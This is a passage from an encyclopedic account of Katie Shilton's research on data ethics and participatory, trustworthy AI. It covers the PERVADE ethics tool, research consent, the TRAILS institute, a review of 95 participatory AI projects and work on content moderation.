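The team concluded that the answer to whether a use of data is ethical is nearly always "it depends" (PERVADE, *The Data Ethics Tool is now live!*). Because that answer is little help to someone planning a study, they built the Data Ethics Decision Support Tool, a free online questionnaire for academic data scientists. Shilton jokingly calls it a Buzzfeed quiz for research ethics. She described its stages in her talk *Excavating Awareness and Power for Trustworthy Data Science* (Shilton, 2023).

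Suppose a team wants to scrape several years of posts from a Reddit forum about depression and train a model to predict which members will get worse. The questions start with the project's goals: whose interests it serves, whether the field or the IRB has clear guidelines, and whether the researchers have more power than the people they are studying. The researchers plainly have more power in this case, and they might consider bringing in people who have had depression.

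The next step is to consider the sources of the data. The posts are broadcasts, but members wrote them for one another. If scraping would break the site's terms of service, the advice is to weigh the risks, be ready to justify the decision, and know the possible legal and reputational consequences. The team then has to decide how to secure the data and how long to keep them.

The analysis stage raises harder problems. Sorting people into "depressed" and "not depressed" may be too crude, linking the posts to other datasets may reveal who wrote them, and a prediction may distress the person it concerns. Vitak and Shilton similarly criticized a 2017 Stanford study in which researchers trained a neural network to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Vitak pointed out that in some countries people can go to jail for being gay, and said researchers in such studies often set out to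 prove that something can be done without asking whether it should be.

Finally, the team must decide what to share. Releasing the dataset would support open science, but someone could find the author of a quoted sentence by typing it into a search engine. Users get advice after each answer and can ask for an emailed summary, which rates the project easy, moderate or difficult. The depression study would probably be rated difficult. Robinson (2024) writes in *A Murky World* that the rating shows how much work a team will need to do to address and explain its choices, and is not meant to discourage the project.

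The tool is voluntary, and the people who most need it may be the least interested. When Vitak demonstrated it at a computational conference, some of the audience were "just kind of scratching their heads". In early 2024 the team was still looking for money for user testing, so there was no good evidence that the tool changed anyone's research. It may do better in teaching, where an instructor can assign it. *The PERVADE Data Ethics Tool* (Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak, 2026) presents it to computing educators as a classroom exercise, with cases such as scraping Reddit and analysing dating profiles.

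### The cost of asking

Many data scientists would reply that they cannot ask for consent. A study may cover 500,000 Twitter accounts, and messaging them all would be spam. Identifying the owners could mean collecting more personal data. Those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused or never replied, which could bias the results. A rule requiring consent might therefore end much useful research on health, harassment or misinformation, while companies went on analysing the same data for profit.

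Shilton accepts much of this. In the CITI Program podcast interview *Navigating Big Data and Data Science Research Ethics*, she said that asking for consent at such a scale may be physically impossible. The team still wants researchers to seek it where they can, particularly for uses likely to surprise people. Where they can't, Shilton suggests publishing the findings where the community will see them, with a note that anyone who posted between certain dates may have been in the study. Researchers can also approach a forum's moderators before collecting data, and ask IRB staff for advice even when the project is exempt from review.

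These measures place little burden on researchers, and the survey suggests that users value some of them. On Reddit, sharing results with the public closed about three-fifths of the gap between how appropriate users rated research that never told people and research that asked them first. On Instagram, it closed only about a quarter. But moderators cannot consent on behalf of thousands of members, and people who learn about a study after publication have lost the chance to refuse. The measures make research more considerate, but they do not give people the choice that the Belmont principle of respect for persons was meant to protect.

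### Governance and training

While the tool works with individual researchers, Shilton was also studying how a whole field changes its standards, through a history of the Menlo Report that she wrote with Megan Finn. When they first interviewed the report's authors, before the pandemic, most feared that it had failed. When Shilton and Finn returned to check quotations, the authors were more hopeful, because more security and network-measurement conferences were requiring ethics statements and citing Menlo. Shilton told the University of Maryland College of Information that this was the first sign of "teeth", since a paper without ethical reflection might not get published. She attributed the change to the authors' service on conference committees. She also thought the Menlo group had recruited plenty of lawyers but too few ethicists and social scientists.

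*Shaping Ethical Computing Cultures* (Shilton, Finn and DuPont, 2021) compared Menlo with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a volunteer organisation whose advocacy from the 1980s influenced many of today's internet watchdogs. Shilton and Finn then won NSF funding to compare past and present attempts to govern research ethics in computer science. They planned to examine how the organisation of these projects affects their results, which compliance methods work, and how participants, outside advocates and practitioners judge success. The University of Maryland College of Information lists the award as $174,075, running from April 2023 to March 2026.

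For the CITI Program, which provides training in research ethics, Shilton compiled a timeline of controversies over research with digital data and found at least one a year since the early 2010s. One of the best-known scandals of the period began in 2013, when a researcher in Britain used an app to collect data on about 270,000 Facebook users. They consented after he told them it was for research, but he then sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used it to target advertising for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Shilton's CITI course, written with Emily Dacquisto of the PERVADE team, covers privacy, data protection, awareness and power.

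At Maryland, Shilton became founding co-director of an undergraduate major in social data science, according to CITI Program's *Katie Shilton, PhD*. Students in the major learn to collect, analyse and interpret data about people.

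## TRAILS and research on trustworthy AI, 2023–2026

In May 2023, as PERVADE was ending, the University of Maryland announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS). Its members are Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. The NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, fund it with a $20 million award. The grant should run from June 2023 to May 2028, according to the University of Maryland's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* page.

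At the launch of TRAILS, its director, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III, said that people often "overtrust" AI systems to do things they are incapable of, and "undertrust" others that could help them. The institute aims to help people trust each system as much as it deserves, and to give a say to communities that AI developers usually overlook. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes four lines of research: participation in AI development, algorithms that reflect the values of the people concerned, how people make sense of AI systems, and governance.

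Shilton is a co-PI of the institute and leads its research on participation. According to Ventsias (2026), Daumé was still director in August 2026, and David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University, was deputy director.

She and Daumé also work together on Maryland's Values-Centered AI initiative, which began with a university Grand Challenges grant. Her Maryland profile lists her as a co-PI. According to TRAILS, the initiative develops concepts and technical methods for AI that puts people's well-being first. Maryland built on both TRAILS and this initiative when it set up a campus-wide AI institute (University of Maryland, 2025), which Daumé also directs.

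Shilton had seen participatory design at CENS, where cyclists helped plan a route-finding app. A cyclist can easily comment on a map, but it is less obvious what a nurse or a charity volunteer can contribute to training a machine-learning model.

### A review of 95 projects

Participatory AI means involving people outside the development team in designing, building, evaluating or governing an AI system. Maria Isabel Magana Arango, a Colombian graduate student working in the United States, and Shilton reviewed 95 such projects in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* to see what their organisers did and whether it could make AI more trustworthy.

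Many participatory projects never produce an academic paper, so the two searched Google and YouTube as well as Google Scholar, in the summer of 2023 and again a year later. They searched in English and Spanish and restricted the results to 2017–2024, although one project they cite, a virtual museum tour for blind visitors, comes from a 2010 paper. They kept only projects that clearly involved people beyond the core research team. For each one they recorded the region, the type of organisation, the methods and the "lens", the theory or motive behind the work.

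They stopped searching when further projects no longer added a new region, lens, method or form of participation. This is a sensible way to collect varied examples, but it means the percentages cannot show how common anything is in the field.

North America and Europe account for 52% of the projects. Asia has eight, Africa seven, Latin America six and Oceania four. Another fourteen involve partners in more than one region, which leaves about seven unaccounted for. Magana Arango and Shilton suggest that searching only in English and Spanish may have contributed to the imbalance. That is plausible for Asia and Africa, but it explains less about Latin America, where they searched in Spanish and still found fewer projects than in Asia.

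The lenses also differed by region. Only Latin American projects took a feminist approach, and African projects tended to emphasise decolonisation and "data justice", which examines who holds power over data. Projects in richer countries more often favoured human-centred design or what the review calls techno-solutionism, the belief that technology and markets can fix social problems. But with only six or seven projects from a continent, one or two more could change the pattern.

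Most of the methods were familiar from community research. Workshops and working groups were the most common (14%), followed by interviews (12%), crowdsourcing (7%) and surveys (4%). Governments used these methods to write AI policy. Canada combined working groups, workshops with companies, public comment periods and seminars with activists and citizens, whereas Colombia relied on public comments and small groups of experts. Between the two rounds of searching, Colombia's AI policy website went offline after a new administration took office. Several other countries' projects also disappeared from the web after changes of government, which removed the public record of what people had been asked.

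### Sharing the tasks of development

The review is most useful for its account of "shared tasks", the steps in building an AI system that outsiders and AI experts carry out together. For the 57 projects with detailed enough descriptions of their methods, Magana Arango and Shilton matched those methods to the stages of developing conventional machine learning systems and large language models.

WeBuildAI shows what sharing a task involves. The charity 412 Food Rescue transports donated food on demand. Someone has to choose who receives each donation, and the most efficient choice may not be the fairest. For example, a nearby organisation might be quicker to reach, while a more distant one serves people in greater need.

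Researchers first worked with the charity to establish what the system was for. Participants then ranked options in pairs and gave scores that set how heavily the algorithm weighed each feature of a match. Finally, the researchers showed participants the resulting models, and participants picked the one that best expressed their beliefs.

In WeBuildAI, participants helped decide how much extra driving was acceptable for the sake of fairness. From interviews alone, the developers might have learned that volunteers cared about fairness, but they would still have had to make that trade-off themselves. The method is limited because people can score only the features on offer, so whoever chooses those features keeps a good deal of power.

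The review contains examples for nearly every stage. The last two columns below list the benefits that Magana Arango and Shilton expect from sharing each task.

| Stage | Example | What participants learn | What developers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | An Indigenous AI project produced the Lakota "Good Way" framework of community values | Why this problem was chosen for automation | A problem suited to the setting |
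| Choosing indicators and data | Legal specialists and engineers shared expertise through role play | Why these data were chosen | Better-informed choices |
| Collecting and labelling data | The Open for Good project encourages people to donate data | What the data include and leave out | A chance to spot bias and unacceptable uses |
| Training the model | First responders labelled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and checked the classifier in real time | What the model optimises | A model tuned to its setting |
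| Writing prompts | No organised project found | How prompts affect outputs | Standard ways to interact with the model |
| Designing the interface | Nurses helped design the interface of a sepsis system | What the outputs do and do not represent | Displays that users can interpret |
| Auditing | Participants at the 2023 Defcon security conference tried to make language models fail | How often the system fails, and how | Reports of unacceptable outputs |
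| Deciding on adoption | Wikipedia communities adapted moderation software to their own needs | Risks, performance and effects on the organisation | None listed |

The main gap was in how people interact with language models. Anyone who writes a prompt participates in some sense, but Magana Arango and Shilton found no organised effort to study how communities choose prompts and interpret the results. Their search ended in 2024, when far fewer people used these models, so newer work may have begun to fill the gap.

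The review is less consistent about how far the field has come. In its findings, it reports "considerable progress" by participatory AI in adapting older methods to AI development, but it concludes that most projects use established methods without much innovation. Both can be true, because much of the innovation comes from a few projects, such as WeBuildAI, while the rest hold workshops. The table therefore shows what at least one project has done at each stage rather than normal practice.

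### Can participation earn trust?

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, and trustworthiness is a property of the system that would justify that trust. In February 2026, Shilton said that "we can't control whether people trust AI or not", but that it is possible to control whether AI systems are trustworthy, and that building in participation is very important for that. The remark appears in *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), from UMIACS, the university's computing institute.

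The review gives the reasoning behind her remark. It uses three kinds of trust that Hoff and Bashir distinguished in their 2015 review of research on trust in automation. Dispositional trust depends on characteristics such as age, culture and personality, which a workshop will not change. Situational trust depends on the setting, the perceived risks and a person's own confidence and expertise. Learned trust comes from experience and from knowing how a system performs. Participation could strengthen the last two, because a volunteer who has helped to weigh the features of a food-matching system knows what it is meant to achieve and where it might go wrong.

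Magana Arango and Shilton concede that relying on participation alone to build trust is expensive, because its effect on participants may reach the wider public only indirectly. They consider its effect on the AI system more important. Participants can tell developers what would be safe, functional and acceptable in a particular setting, and the resulting improvements also benefit people who did not take part.

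The second argument is stronger. A nurse who points out a confusing warning has improved the software for every nurse on the ward. The first argument is more complicated, because people who learn about a system's risks may trust it less. Someone who spends an afternoon making a chatbot fail could reasonably leave more suspicious of it. TRAILS ought to count that as a success if the chatbot is unreliable, though a company that organised the exercise to win customers might not.

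The review also does not measure trust. Magana Arango and Shilton worked from descriptions of projects and reasoned about their likely effects, and they call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". UMIACS went further, summarising Shilton as saying that participation is one of the key components required for people to trust AI. People trust lifts and aircraft they had no part in designing, largely because others inspect them and they rarely fail. Participation may help to produce a similar record of inspection and reliability for AI, but the review cannot show that trust requires it.

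### Participation washing

Critics' harsher objection is that organisations consult people for show, a practice they call "participation washing". A company might hold a few workshops, change nothing and then advertise its product as inclusive, using people's time and knowledge to protect its own reputation.

Magana Arango and Shilton accept that this happens. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from empty exercises through consultation and partnership to citizen control. On this view, participation that does not shift power can become extractive. They also warn that some projects involve only a product's direct users and ignore other people it affects, and that participation alone cannot prevent the harm AI may do.

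Their own collection spans much of the ladder. In Masakhane, community members lead the development of machine translation for languages with few digital resources. In Google's SynthBio, a language model drafted entries for a dataset and crowdworkers edited them. The review presents SynthBio as an innovative form of participation, but editing a company's dataset gives people much less influence than deciding what the company should build. Magana Arango and Shilton judged that some of the most innovative projects came from non-governmental organisations, which often have close ties to communities and more reason to share power with them.

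Their main remedy is for organisers to report who took part, how power was divided and which design decisions participants influenced. They could not match methods to stages of development for 38 of the 95 projects they reviewed, because those projects gave too little detail.

Fuller reports would make empty exercises easier to spot, but organisers would still write the reports themselves, so a company could describe its workshops at length and leave out the advice it rejected. The review has the same weakness, because it relied on what projects published about themselves and did not ask participants whether anyone had listened. Reports would be more convincing if participants could add their own accounts, or if an outsider could compare what participants asked for with what the developers built.

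### Volunteer moderators

Shilton has also studied volunteer moderators, who remove rule-breaking posts from many online forums and whose work AI developers were already trying to automate. Automated filters can help, but determined users evade them with coded language, and moderators find the filters hard to adapt to their own communities. Shilton, Daumé, the security researcher Michelle Mazurek and Sarah Gilbert of Cornell run a project on these problems, described in the EViD Lab's *Community-Centered Design of Automated Content Moderation*.

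They planned to train software on decisions moderators had already made. The software would suggest decisions and explain them, and auditing tools would let members check whether moderators were following the community's rules, according to the University of Maryland's *DASS* page.

In *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (2024), Cao, Domingo and colleagues tested whether existing software met moderators' needs. Many earlier researchers had concentrated on detecting toxic or hateful posts, but a forum may also forbid posts that are off topic or lack sources. The team first compared the rules of three forums with the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found no model for some of them. Then they asked leading language models to flag violations of one forum's rules, and surveyed volunteer moderators about what would be useful. The language models' performance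 was moderate to low on a significant portion of the rules.

The performance results are now dated because much stronger language models have appeared since 2024. The mismatch between what researchers had built and what moderators needed will probably last longer, because a better toxicity detector still does not enforce a rule about sources. A survey is a fairly limited form of participation, but this one gave reason to question the choice of problem, which is the first task in the review's table. More recently, TRAILS reported that Maryland researchers had identified where language models could help volunteer moderators and where human judgement remains essential.

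### AI in teaching

Daumé and Shilton belonged to a group that won the social innovation category of Maryland's Invention of the Year competition for a technology that teaches students in any discipline about AI and information literacy. TRAILS reported separately on Shilton's comments about TeachGPT, an AI tutor. She said such tutors can offer more individual learning and encourage students to ask questions, but that classroom interaction is still vital.

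In an interview about AI-powered phone scams aimed at older people, Shilton also said that a key way to improve public trust in AI is to include the people it affects in its design. This could help a bank or telephone company design warnings that older customers understand, but it would do little to stop scammers, because they aren't trying to earn trust in AI.

### Local government and tech workers

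Shilton's newest TRAILS project extends research on participation to city and county offices. In August 2026 the institute awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. One grant went to Shilton, Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher at George Washington University, and Jwan Khisro, a postdoctoral researcher at Maryland.

They will conduct case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to learn how officials define trustworthy AI, whether they involve the public in decisions about using it, and how they handle accountability. Ventsias reports that the researchers intend to produce practical guidance for local governments across the country. The project is too new to have findings. Following decisions inside local governments could let the researchers see whether public comments changed them, evidence that the 95-project review lacked.

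Shilton is also interviewing parents who work in technology about the career advice they give their children, together with Norman Su, an associate professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. *Future of Work Interviews* invited parents to talk for about an hour, over coffee in the Silicon Valley area or on Zoom. Shilton and Su note that technology was a booming career choice when these parents were at school, and that AI may now be changing their daily work. They want to know what the parents' advice reveals about the future of work, which they argue universities need to understand.

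The study appears to be still under way. The University of Maryland's *Research News* page lists a September 2026 article about it and an October Yahoo Life piece that features Shilton. According to the Yahoo headline, 62% of workers would rather their children became electricians than software developers. That figure should not be taken as a result of her study, because interviews with volunteers from one industry, many of them in one region, cannot show what workers in general want. They are better suited to finding out why people who build the technology might steer their children towards it or away from it.
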